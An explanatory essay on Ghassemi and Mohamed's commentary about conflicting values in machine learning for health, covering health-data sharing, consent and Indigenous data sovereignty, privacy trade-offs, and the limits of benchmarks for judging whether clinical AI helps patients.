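# Marzyeh Ghassemi and Shakir Mohamed on the values of machine learning for health

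## The commentary, its authors and its argument

Machine learning for health is research that trains models on medical data to predict illness, diagnose it or guide care. In *Machine learning and health need better values*, a short commentary published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2022, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Shakir Mohamed argue that the field has inherited conflicting values from medicine, computer science and business. They think researchers should choose among these values openly, with human dignity and justice in mind. A value here is something a research community treats as worth pursuing, such as openness, speed or privacy. The commentary is a perspective piece with no experiment or new data, and Ghassemi and Mohamed base their case on history and earlier studies, some of them Ghassemi's.

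### The authors

Ghassemi's interest in the subject dates from a meeting during her doctorate at MIT, which she describes in MIT News' *Improving health, one machine learning system at a time*. She had trained models to predict patients' outcomes using all the available data, as was common at the time. Leo Celi, a member of her thesis committee, asked whether she had checked how well the models worked for patients of different genders, insurance types and self-reported races. She checked and found gaps between groups. Much of her work since then concerns robustness, meaning whether a model that performs well in one hospital or for one group of patients also performs well elsewhere. Performance often drops, and her group found that a model balanced for fairness at one site can lose that balance at another.

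In 2022 Ghassemi held posts in MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and its Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, and a research chair at the Vector Institute in Toronto. She is now an associate professor at MIT and, according to Zewe (2026) in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a principal investigator at the university's Jameel Clinic for machine learning in health. Her recent work includes models that predict complications such as preeclampsia and preterm birth. McCormick (2026), in *Could AI be used to predict pregnancy complications?*, reports that the team trained them on the records of more than 400,000 pregnancies.

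Mohamed grew up in South Africa, began to study machine learning at Cambridge in 2007, and joined DeepMind in 2013, when it was a small London start-up not yet owned by Google. TIME's *Shakir Mohamed* credits him with some of the early research on generative models, which learn the patterns in a body of data well enough to produce new examples. In 2017 he co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, a charity that builds AI research across Africa. He was at DeepMind when the commentary appeared, and his website now lists him as a director for research there. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), chose him for its 2026 award for AI that benefits humanity, and mentioned his work on health records and on predicting organ damage.

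Mohamed has long combined the technical and social sides of his work. In his talk *Machine Learning with Social Purpose*, Mohamed (2023) argued for both generative models and more "sociotechnical" research. The word describes a system whose results depend on people, institutions and incentives as well as on technology, and Ghassemi and Mohamed apply it to health care in their commentary.

### Two traditions

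Machine learning for health inherits medicine's rules for research on human beings. A tribunal at Nuremberg set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and a US commission produced the Belmont Report in 1978, after the scandal of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) draw three principles from these documents as a minimum standard. Researchers should protect individual autonomy (respect for persons), maximise the benefit to society while minimising the harm to individuals (beneficence), and spread the risks of research across society (justice).

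Machine learning has habits rather than founding documents of this sort. Researchers post code, data and papers online, often before any journal or conference has accepted the work. Ghassemi and Mohamed name the field's key values as openness, reproducibility and scalability. They write that a researcher expects to reproduce a new paper's results within a day if the trained model is available, and within perhaps a week if some training is needed.

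They offer no measurement to support this description. Two months later, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) published one in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, a total of over 3,500 sentences, and marked every property that a sentence presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and efficiency in 84%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the annotators had been looking for ethical principles from the start. About 68% mentioned no social need or effect.

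These figures support the commentary's worry better than they support its description of the field. Openness, which Ghassemi and Mohamed put first, is not among the six most common values in the count, perhaps because researchers share code but seldom boast about it in an introduction. The count is also dated, and it covers famous papers in general machine learning, very few of which were probably written with patients in mind.

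In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) made a newer and much larger count, using word-list classifiers to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Interdisciplinary fields such as computational biology mentioned openness more often than traditional computer science did, and novelty and efficiency less often. Machine learning for health is presumably closer to those fields, so openness may be a fair choice for it after all. Mentions of seven of the ten values also rose over the decade in abstracts on AI, but the method cannot separate a change in what people care about from a change in how they write abstracts.

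### What each author brought

Most of the commentary's material had already been published. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed and colleagues had argued that science is never guided only by "epistemic" values, such as consistency and falsifiability. They held that moral and social values have a legitimate part in deciding which projects researchers take up and how they apply the results, so it matters whose values those are and who has the power to impose them. They explained that power through coloniality, the patterns of power from colonial rule that persist after it has ended. One form they described is "ethics dumping", where an organisation tries out a system abroad because the safeguards there are weaker. Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, for example, developed its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. In response, they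 drew on decolonial thought to demand that research and design place the needs of marginalised people at the centre. They also admitted that dividing the world into powerful centres and weak peripheries can reduce real lives to a binary.

The commentary's method began in the same paper. Some ethicists wanted to respond to AI by adding principles to the Belmont list. Others, including Jess Whittlestone and colleagues, thought it more useful to study the tensions that arise when people put existing principles into practice. Mohamed and his co-authors leaned towards the second approach, and two years later he and Ghassemi organised their commentary around tensions.

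Ghassemi's contribution dealt more directly with how models are built. She was the last author of *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021), a review that divides the making of a health model into five stages and shows how injustice can enter at each. Its running example is Black mothers in the United States, who die in childbirth at three times the rate of white women.

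1. Problem selection: maternal mortality is an understudied subject, so fewer people build models for it in the first place.
2. Data collection: three quarters of Black women give birth at hospitals that serve mainly Black patients, and these hospitals have higher rates of complications. Records may therefore differ in quality and quantity.
3. Outcome definition: a general definition of maternal complications may miss conditions such as fibroids.
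4. Algorithm development: a model may have no way to account for social bias. In Brooklyn, Black mothers in the richest neighbourhoods have worse outcomes than white, Hispanic and Asian mothers in the poorest, so income and address do not explain the gap.
5. After deployment, which is the use of a model in real care, a biased risk score can turn the disparity into routine policy.

The commentary repeats these five stages almost word for word, as the places where researchers must consider ethics and human dignity. The review is more useful for someone building a model because it links a particular mistake to each stage. The commentary covers commerce in more depth than the review does, and it also discusses consent and privacy, which the review explicitly sets aside.

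### The argument

Laid out in order, which is not quite how Ghassemi and Mohamed present it, the argument has four steps.

1. Values guide every choice in research: the topic, the collaborators, the methods, the standard of correctness, and later the product, its deployment and the policy around it.
2. The values now present in the field conflict. Medicine brings respect for persons and the duty to do no harm, machine learning brings openness and scale, and the surrounding economy brings cost-effectiveness and the commercial interests of developers.
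3. Which values a community codifies often depends on who in it has power.
4. The choice among values must therefore be deliberate.

The third step takes up one paragraph near the end, which gives three hypothetical cases. If junior researchers do the peer review, newer high-risk topics may score better. If funders favour the clinical problems of certain communities, clinicians may specialise in those and neglect others. If regulators judge a technology by its average performance, companies may not bother to guarantee that it works for minorities. Chen and colleagues had already illustrated the funding case with figures. Sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients, and cystic fibrosis, which is more common in white patients, are genetic disorders of similar severity, but the US National Institutes of Health spends 3.4 times as much per affected person on cystic fibrosis.

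The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The fourth needs more support, since a research group could accept the first three and still deliberately put speed ahead of careful validation. Ghassemi and Mohamed rule this out through a commitment to dignity and justice, which they assume rather than derive from the other steps. They also offer no procedure for ranking two good values that conflict. Steps three and four are in some tension too. The abstract calls for "introspection", but if power decides which values win, researchers who examine their consciences will change little unless they also hold the power. The authors seem to see this, because they turn to regulation straight after their three cases.

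Ghassemi and Mohamed treat justice unevenly. They open by giving respect for persons, beneficence and "non-malfeasance" as examples of medicine's key values, but leave out justice, although they name the Belmont Report in the same sentence. In the conclusion, they call implementing justice "necessary". The omission is probably a drafting slip, since the list only gives examples and both authors had given justice a prominent place in their earlier papers. Still, the conclusion relies most on a value they haven't introduced, and they don't explain how to weigh it against the others.

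### Four headings and their tensions

A summary table sorts the conflicts under four headings. The first, "Values of openness", covers the conflicts between fast iteration and the validation of deployed models, and between the spread of knowledge and privacy. Ghassemi and Mohamed object that strong results in one narrow setting can reach the community before anyone has thought about what they mean. Anyone with an internet connection can then download a model and use it, and a tool intended to share out health resources more efficiently may end up depriving the people it was meant to serve. They point to aviation and space exploration, where engineers rigorously study how a technical aid changes practice, while machine learning researchers tend to leave such questions to later "implementers". The commentary does not use the word "benchmark", meaning a fixed set of data or questions with a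 score, and the fuller case against benchmarks came later. Ghassemi and Mohamed also write that some institutions cite privacy to refuse access to data that they sell or exploit themselves.

In "Biased legacies in datasets", Ghassemi and Mohamed describe a tension between the efficiency of using existing data and the danger of replicating colonial medicine. They present several episodes as one value placed above another. The Tuskegee study put data above dignity, and in the genocide in Namibia, science served racial ideology at the expense of equality. They also cite questions about illegal exports of blood samples during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 (data above consent) and the suggestion by some scientists that COVID-19 vaccines be tested first in Africa (the safety of rich countries above global equity). These episodes do not carry equal weight, because Tuskegee is a documented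 crime against patients, the blood exports are an open question, and the vaccine testing was a proposal. More direct evidence about the data modellers use is that classic health datasets came from groups made up mostly of white men of European descent.

"Improving medical evaluation with machine learning" discusses two conflicts, one between commercialisation and open research and the other between correcting human mistakes and extending them. Health systems often put value for money ahead of racial equity or patients' trust, and a model that learns from their decisions will learn the same priorities. The authors contrast an algorithm that used spending as a proxy for illness, and therefore passed over Black patients, with a study of knee pain in which a model reduced disparities. They take the two cases as proof that the harm is avoidable.

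The last heading is "Maintaining and enhancing human dignity", and its tension has a puzzling label, "efficient re-use of data vs. scientific representation". The text beneath it is about using data outside the context in which people gave it. A patient who has to tell a doctor certain things may accept that researchers will learn from this information, but may not want a private company to have it, even with the name removed. Indigenous communities have also given genetic data for the study of one disease, and researchers have used it to study something else. Ghassemi and Mohamed concede that there is no clearly best way to obtain meaningful consent for later uses.

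### What they ask for

Ghassemi and Mohamed address most of their requests to researchers. They ask researchers to match the pace of their work to the high level of evidence that clinical use requires, which in many medical settings means slower study designs. They also want researchers to audit their models during development, analyse performance in more detail, and agree on their own standards where no regulation exists. They ask researchers to question the human judgements behind a label, the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict, and to study gaps between groups as the effect of living in unequal societies, never as "biological fate". When a model does worse for Black women, Ghassemi and Mohamed want hospitals to respond by auditing their own care and alerting or training their doctors.

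Ghassemi and Mohamed want regulators to set clear rules on how data holders can and should make health data available for audit and research, under legal protection. They also suggest that the US Food and Drug Administration might require developers to disclose subgroup performance (a model's accuracy for each group of patients) before and after deployment. This suggestion is the most specific in the piece, and it directly addresses the worry about averages.

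Ghassemi and Mohamed propose research panels on consent, commercialisation and openness, modelled on the groups that wrote SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, two sets of guidelines for clinical trials of AI. International teams of researchers would lead the panels. It is odd for Mohamed to stop there, since he co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, which called for putting marginalised people at the centre of the research process. The commentary praises participation and partnership with patients, but it gives patients no stated place on the panels and no vote on what happens to their data.

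## Open health data, consent and control by communities

Ghassemi and Mohamed claim that health research shares too little data, but also that sharing data can betray the people it describes. On the first point, they write that health has been "lagging in openness metrics", partly because few medical datasets are as open as those in the rest of machine learning.

The rest of the field has become much more open. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Most of the change came from code, which went from 13% to 69%, while the use of open datasets rose from 68% to 91%. All five conferences cover AI in general, so the figures don't show how far health lags today.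 They do suggest that part of the gap has little to do with privacy, because researchers can share code without sharing patient data.

### Hospital A and the technical remedies

Ghassemi and Mohamed accuse some institutions of using privacy as an excuse. To illustrate, they imagine a Hospital A that sells its patients' data to aggregators at a high price, or lets only its own researchers use the data so that its contributions to science are worth more. When outsiders ask for access, the hospital can cite privacy. Engineers have two standard answers to privacy objections, but Ghassemi and Mohamed call both poor fits.

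Federated learning keeps the records where they are:

1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records.
3. The hospital sends back the model's parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted, and no records.
4. The coordinator combines the parameters into a central model, often by averaging them, and may repeat the round.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one patient from the finished model. An algorithm M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible outputs,

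Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one patient hardly changes the odds of any result, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ordinary training calculates the adjustment that would reduce the model's error on each record, then applies the average. The private version caps the size of each record's adjustment and adds random noise before updating the model.

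Suppose a university team wants a hospital's records to predict sepsis, and the hospital refuses on grounds of privacy. The team offers to use federated learning with differential privacy, so that no record would leave the hospital and the model would reveal little about any patient. The hospital still has its original reasons to refuse. If outsiders can train on the records for free, aggregators may pay less for them, and the hospital's own researchers lose their head start. Ghassemi and Mohamed conclude that the problem is a conflict of values, so they turn to regulators.

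The logic is sound, but they name no real hospital that behaves this way, and the closest evidence is weak. In *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024) also suspect that some creators of datasets want to keep them exclusive for professional reward. A patient sued Google and the University of Chicago's medical centre over records shared in a research partnership, but that case shows a hospital giving data to a company, not refusing it to anyone else. There may also be many hospitals like Hospital B that have no buyers and sincerely fear a leak, and the team's offer could be enough for them. Making the offer would help to tell the two kinds of hospital apart, although a hospital might also refuse because of the work of preparing its data in the same way as every other site, which federated learning requires.

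### What differential privacy costs small groups

Ghassemi's group had found a further problem with differential privacy that the commentary doesn't mention. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained models with and without differential privacy on 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. They scored each model by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

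| Task | No privacy | High privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care (logistic regression) | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Stay of more than three days (logistic regression) | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Start of a drug to raise blood pressure (logistic regression) | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Diagnosis from chest X-rays, average of 14 labels (neural network) | 0.84 | 0.49 |

On handwritten digits, a standard test with no rare cases, the same high privacy setting cut accuracy only from 98.8% to 93.8%. The loss is larger in medicine because so many patients are unusual. A patient with a rare history has a large, unusual effect on the model during training. Clipping limits the size of that effect, and the added noise hides much of what remains. Common patterns survive because thousands of patients affect the model in the same way. Patients who die in intensive care are a minority, so the method loses much of the information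 a model needs to predict death.

Suriyakumar and colleagues then estimated how much each group of training patients helped the logistic regression predict death. A positive number means that the group reduced the model's errors. The average influence of patients who had died fell from 2.28 to 0.04 under high privacy. In predictions for Black patients, the influence of other Black patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12, and white patients replaced them as the most helpful group. Influence varied enormously between patients, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. Standard fairness measures showed no significant gap between groups, probably because the private models predicted so poorly for everyone. A hospital that relied on those measures would have missed the change in which patients influenced the predictions.

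The group rejected giving unusual patients less privacy, because a Black mother in the United States would then have to choose between a model that might reveal that she had an abortion and one that predicts her risks badly. They instead suggested adapting the clipping to each patient and setting a different standard for releasing data to for-profit companies.

### The case for sharing more

The alternative is to share the records themselves and accept some risk to patients' privacy. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *Global healthcare fairness*. The paper's last author, Leo Celi, was on Ghassemi's thesis committee. They start from a mathematical result by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, which rules out perfect anonymity for any data release, including summary statistics. The risk can never be zero, so society has to decide how much to accept.

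They think people consider the risks of sharing health data but overlook the harm of not sharing it. Doctors around the world follow guidelines built mostly on studies from a handful of rich countries. Every new restriction makes it harder for a hospital in Uganda or the Philippines to contribute its own records, because compliance takes money and trained staff. Models then keep learning from the same few populations. They also worry that federated learning would hide bias, since each researcher sees only local data.

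They searched the medical literature for reports of anyone publicly re-identifying people in open health data and found few. They also searched more than 10,000 US news publications from September 2016 to September 2021. Of 186 relevant stories, 143 discussed re-identification in theory, 20 covered research and 23 described real cases, none involving health data. Thieves prefer hospital servers, where records still include names and financial details.

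This is a serious argument, though its authors acknowledge that no data directly support their prediction about poorer countries. The searches are weaker evidence than they seem, because an insurer or a blackmailer who identified a patient would have no reason to tell a newspaper. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes a real case, in which a broadcaster obtained Health Canada's database of drug reactions, matched one record to the obituary of a 26-year-old woman, and contacted her family. A search of US news would have missed this case because it happened in Canada.

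Better evidence comes from MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, whose third version Ghassemi helped to create. Balagopalan and colleagues report no known re-identification of patients since its first release in 1996, and more than 5,500 citations of the third version alone. They favour completely open sharing where possible. Celi, who also co-wrote this article, works at the laboratory that runs MIMIC, so the report of no re-identification comes from people with a stake in the database. MIMIC is also less open than a typical machine learning dataset. Users must sign an agreement that, among other things, requires them to share their code, so the database's history is better evidence for controlled access than for free download.

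Events at UK Biobank have since shown how much depends on such agreements. It holds DNA sequences, scans and health records from half a million volunteers and lets researchers use them under contract. In April 2026 it suspended access after someone listed participants' data for sale in China, as Times Higher Education (2026) reported in *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*. The data had gone to three research institutions. According to the technology site The Next Web, an earlier *Guardian* investigation found that researchers had inadvertently posted UK Biobank data on the code-sharing site GitHub dozens of times. One dataset held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. Presumably some of these researchers meant only to share their code, as is expected in open science.

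The records carried no names, but according to Join the Claim, a claims-marketing site and so not a neutral source, the *Guardian* identified one participant. UK Biobank (2026) apologised in its oversight committee's report for being too slow to police researchers' use of the data. It plans to have an automated check in place around the end of 2026 to stop records about individuals from leaving its platform. Seastedt and colleagues never promised zero risk, and their threshold argument still holds if one volunteer in half a million has been identified, but their finding that the known cases of re-identification did not involve health data looks out of date.

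### Two collections of blood

The argument over re-identification is about strangers learning who a patient is, but in the two Indigenous cases that Ghassemi and Mohamed describe, the researchers knew whose blood they held.

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people in Arizona. *Genetic Research among the Havasupai* (Sterling, 2011) recounts that in 1989 members asked an anthropologist they trusted at Arizona State University why diabetes was becoming more common among them. He brought in a geneticist who also wanted to study schizophrenia, and reportedly told her the tribe would not be interested. About 100 members signed a form that allowed research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Most had not finished high school, many spoke English as a second language, and all believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research.

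The researchers did not find the genetic link they were looking for. They and others then used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration from Asia. In *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, Kabata (2024) cites an investigation that counted 23 publications, 15 of them on subjects other than diabetes. The tribe found out in 2003, banned the university's employees from its land and sued. The two sides settled out of court in April 2010. The university's governing board paid $700,000 to 41 members, returned the remaining blood and agreed to help with education and health services.

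Ghassemi and Mohamed mistakenly date this collection to the 1980s. Kabata dates the first samples to June 1990 and the later ones to between 1991 and 1994, and the Arizona Court of Appeals also places them in the early 1990s in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). The correct date makes the case slightly worse, because the collection was still going on in 1991, when the US government published the Common Rule, which requires informed consent for most research on people.

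The date given, the 1980s, is correct for the Nuu-chah-nulth of Vancouver Island. Between 1982 and 1985 Richard Ward, a geneticist at the University of British Columbia, took blood from 883 of them to study arthritis. According to *Genetic researcher uses Nuu-chah-nulth blood for unapproved studies in Genetic Anthropology*, in the community's newspaper Ha-Shilth-Sa, the consent form dealt specifically with rheumatic disease. Ward found no genetic cause and never told the donors that he hadn't. He took the blood with him to Utah and then to Oxford, used it to study their ancestry, and lent it to other researchers.

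The story broke in 2000. In *Ward Responds*, an interview with the newspaper, Ward pointed out that the original form let anyone withdraw. The interviewer asked how people could have withdrawn without knowing where he or their blood was, and Ward accepted that this was his fault. He died in 2003, and the samples reached Canada the following January. The community sent what was left for disposal in July 2013, as Ha-Shilth-Sa reported in *Blood taken for research destroyed*.

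Consent failed in different ways in the Ward and Havasupai cases, which the commentary presents as one story. Ward broke a narrow agreement, and someone with the power to enforce it could have stopped him. The Havasupai had signed a broad agreement that they understood narrowly, so strictly enforcing it might have protected the researchers.

### What communities ask for

Advocates of Indigenous data governance seek what Kabata describes as sovereignty, which goes beyond better consent forms. Many Indigenous peoples regard their genome as sacred and as part of a shared heritage, so they claim collective authority over its use. Genomic scientists tend to treat knowledge of the genome as the common property of humanity.

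In the Indigenous view, one person's consent cannot be enough, because a finding about some members describes all of them. The Havasupai found the work on inbreeding demeaning, and the work on migration contradicted their beliefs about where they came from. Removing donors' names does not prevent such harm. Differential privacy has the same limit, because it hides individual records but tries to preserve facts about the group, which caused the harm in this case.

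In *DNA on loan*, Arbour and Cook (2006) propose that researchers treat a sample as borrowed for the purpose the donor agreed to. Larry Baird, a Nuu-chah-nulth donor who campaigned for the return of donors' blood, said "what is inside this skin is mine." In 2003 the tribal council voted to create a research ethics committee to review every proposal involving its people.

John Armstrong, a doctor in the Nuu-chah-nulth village of Ahousaht, told Wiwchar (2004), a reporter for Ha-Shilth-Sa, that elders still wanted more research on arthritis so that their grandchildren would not develop it. Other First Nations have shown that such research is possible. *Increased frequency of TIGIT+ CD4 T Cell subset in autoantibody-positive first-degree relatives* draws on a long-running arthritis study in central Canada, in which Elders share oversight and communities sign research agreements. But a team that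 studied COVID-19 among the Nuu-chah-nulth told Ha-Shilth-Sa, in *Scientists use collaborative research methods in Nuu-chah-nulth COVID study*, that their work took much longer because they first wanted to build trust.

Deciding who speaks for the community is a harder problem. The San are scattered across several countries in southern Africa. When researchers published the genome of a San man in 2010, San organisations objected that nobody had sought their approval, although the participants had consented on video. Kabata cites later research which found that San people in South Africa make such decisions without consulting the San Council. Where no body has clear authority, collective consent can give one group a veto over other people's choices.

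### Volunteers, records and rules

Most patients whose records train medical models have no committee to represent them. UK Biobank and All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, ask volunteers for explicit consent to use their biological samples. But Ghassemi and Mohamed note that much research on electronic health records proceeds without explicit consent. Research using the MIMIC database is an example. Electronic health records include people who would be too ill, busy or distrustful to join a study, which makes the records valuable for building models that work for everybody.

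Consent and security are separate matters. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to research, but their data was later put up for sale. MIMIC's patients never gave explicit consent, and none is known to have been identified. Patients also care about who receives their data. Seastedt and colleagues cite a survey in which most were comfortable sharing their information with their own hospital but uncomfortable sharing it with companies.

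The law mostly does not reflect that preference. Under the United States rules, as Seastedt and colleagues described them in 2022, a holder may share de-identified records without restriction, so Hospital A's sales could be legal. In Britain, research ethics committees help to scrutinise how biobanks are designed and run, according to the Health Research Authority (2026) in *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*. The European Union has come closest to what the commentary asks for. Its European Health Data Space regulation entered into force in March 2025. As adopted, it will require hospitals to make records available for approved research from 2029, while letting patients opt out.

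### Where access and consent collide

A regulator can often widen access and strengthen consent together, for example by forbidding exclusive sales while letting patients refuse commercial use. But suppose a regulator orders a hospital to release twenty years of records from patients it never asked, some of whom have since died or moved away. If the hospital asks everyone it can find, the work will take years and the answers will come disproportionately from people who trust hospitals. If it asks nobody, it will again be using data out of context, which the commentary condemns. The commentary doesn't settle which to choose, because its "meaningful legal protections" could describe either course and it gives no way to rank values.

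Researchers could measure much of the trade-off between open health data and patients' control over it. A health system could randomly assign patients to an opt-out, a single broad request for consent, or a request for each study. Researchers would then train the same model on the records from each arm, test all three versions on one separate set of patients, and report the results for each group. The differences would show how much consent requirements reduce accuracy, and for which groups. To measure the privacy risk of open data, data holders could pay teams to try to re-identify people in their released datasets, so that the estimate no longer depends on attackers revealing themselves.

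Regulators could test the charge against Hospital A just by requiring hospitals to record every request for data that they refuse, with the reason, and every sale of data that they make. If the same hospitals often cite privacy to researchers but sell to aggregators, Ghassemi and Mohamed are right about the incentive, and a legal duty to share data would do more than better software. Such records would not capture the Havasupai objections to a study of their origins, because the tribe was defending its right to decide, and a more accurate model would not make up for losing that right.

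## Good test results and evidence that patients benefit

A researcher can test a new model on stored records and post the result online within days. Finding out whether the model helps patients can take more than a year, because a clinic has to use it and someone has to follow what happens to the patients. This difference in pace is why Ghassemi and Mohamed worry about fast publication, since a tool improves care only if it changes what people in the clinic do.

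### How a good model can fail to help

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, ran into several of these problems while building AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes during a visit. It uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's development in unusual detail.

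Good advice can come too late. Penda considered running the tool when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. The tool now runs each time a clinician finishes an important field in the record.

Staff can also ignore the tool's advice. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from the first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers found many cases where the advice was correct and nobody acted on it. The second version runs automatically and interrupts only for serious problems, because clinicians who see too many warnings stop reading them.

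Sometimes the clinic or its patients differ from what the developers expected. Early versions of the second tool required fuller medical histories than Penda's clinicians could realistically write, so the team relaxed the rule. In a much larger example, researchers published several hundred models to predict or diagnose COVID-19, but Balagopalan and colleagues report that only a handful were promising enough for real clinics.

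A test on stored records would miss the first two problems entirely, since nobody has to act on the model's answer.

### The case against benchmarks

Balagopalan and colleagues distinguish machine learning *on* healthcare data, which treats medicine as a source of interesting technical problems, from machine learning *for* healthcare, which starts from something patients need. They think the field rewards the first kind. Researchers concentrate on a few public datasets and predict outcomes recorded in them, such as death or length of hospital stay, while maternal mortality gets less attention. Their main goal is usually a better score, which fits Birhane and colleagues' finding that performance is the value machine learning papers mention most.

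As a remedy, they revive "impact challenges", which are goals defined by a real-world result instead of a score. Kiri Wagstaff, a co-author, proposed a set of them for all of machine learning in 2012. One was to save a human life through a diagnosis or treatment that a machine learning system recommended.

It is hard to check whether a tool benefits patients. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report about a clinician named Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a child's condition she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication. The tool may well have saved that child from serious harm, but we can't tell from one case how many other patients it helped, or whether it made anyone's care worse. To find out, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians had the tool with patients whose clinicians did not.

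Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), with Ghassemi as last author, make the most explicit case against relying on scores in their ICML position paper, *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*. They argue that developers can use benchmarks to choose promising models, but never to justify using one in patient care. They write that many models at the top of a benchmark have failed at clinical tasks that seemed closely related, while others with modest scores have clearly helped patients. They call for more prospective studies, which follow patients from the moment a tool comes into use, and for policies that reward them.

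The paper circulates under two titles. Healthy ML, the website of Ghassemi's group, still lists it as *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, but a record from after the conference has the "Cannot Establish" title, so that is probably the final one. In the earlier abstract, benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness, a claim that a good enough benchmark could disprove. In the later abstract, they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The later claim sounds harsher, but it allows for a benchmark to be very informative as long as nobody treats it as sufficient, so the authors and their critics may disagree less than the titles suggest.

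Two of the same authors, Olawale Salaudeen and Haoran Zhang, later led *Avoiding Common Failures in AI for Health and Medicine*, which Ghassemi also co-wrote. It appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, bringing the subject to biologists and doctors who don't usually read machine learning conference papers.

### Better benchmarks

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues for better tests. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Popular medical benchmarks take their questions from licensing exams, which examiners refined over decades by watching how people performed. A student who passes can presumably also hold a conversation and notice that a patient looks grey, but a model may pass without any such ability, so the exam's record with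 humans doesn't show that it is a valid test for models. Alaa and colleagues checked popular benchmarks against real clinical data and found significant gaps, but they conclude that the same kind of check could help people design valid benchmarks.

In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers stress-tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by altering the questions in standard benchmarks. They removed images, swapped them for others, or shuffled the order of the answers. Leading models could often guess the right answer with the image missing, yet slight changes to a question could confuse them. The models also produced convincing explanations with faulty reasoning. A model that answers a question about a scan without seeing the scan must be relying on something else, such as clues in the wording.

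Critics of benchmarks cite results like these, but defenders can cite them too, because the researchers exposed the weakness with an inexpensive test that involved no patients, and future benchmarks could include the same alterations. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) offers a guideline for such repairs. The faults it lists include contamination, where test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, and a failure to test whether models recognise their own uncertainty.

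### A chatbot alone and a chatbot with a user

A benchmark is harder to fix when the problem arises in the interaction between the model and its user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

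When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than they did. The models alone chose the correct course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

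In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used these data to work out how much of the gap a better benchmark could close. They treat the gap as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption that fails in real use:

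performance in use − performance on the benchmark = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + …

They then dropped the assumptions one at a time.

| Situation | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model receives the doctors' full description | 95% |
| Model receives one message written by a lay user | 83% |
| Model holds a conversation with a lay user | 64% |
| User gives a final answer | 34% |

The first two drops, 31 points in all, come from what they call task assumptions, which are about who writes the questions and how the conversation runs. A benchmark built from real conversations could account for both. They attribute the other 30 points to outcome assumptions, about what people do with the advice, which they say only studies of behaviour can test. They want each benchmark to come with a "BenchmarkCard" that lists its assumptions, so that a hospital can see which ones don't hold there. Conferences could require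 the card with every submission. Evaluation would then start with the benchmark and test further assumptions in stages before anyone relies on the model.

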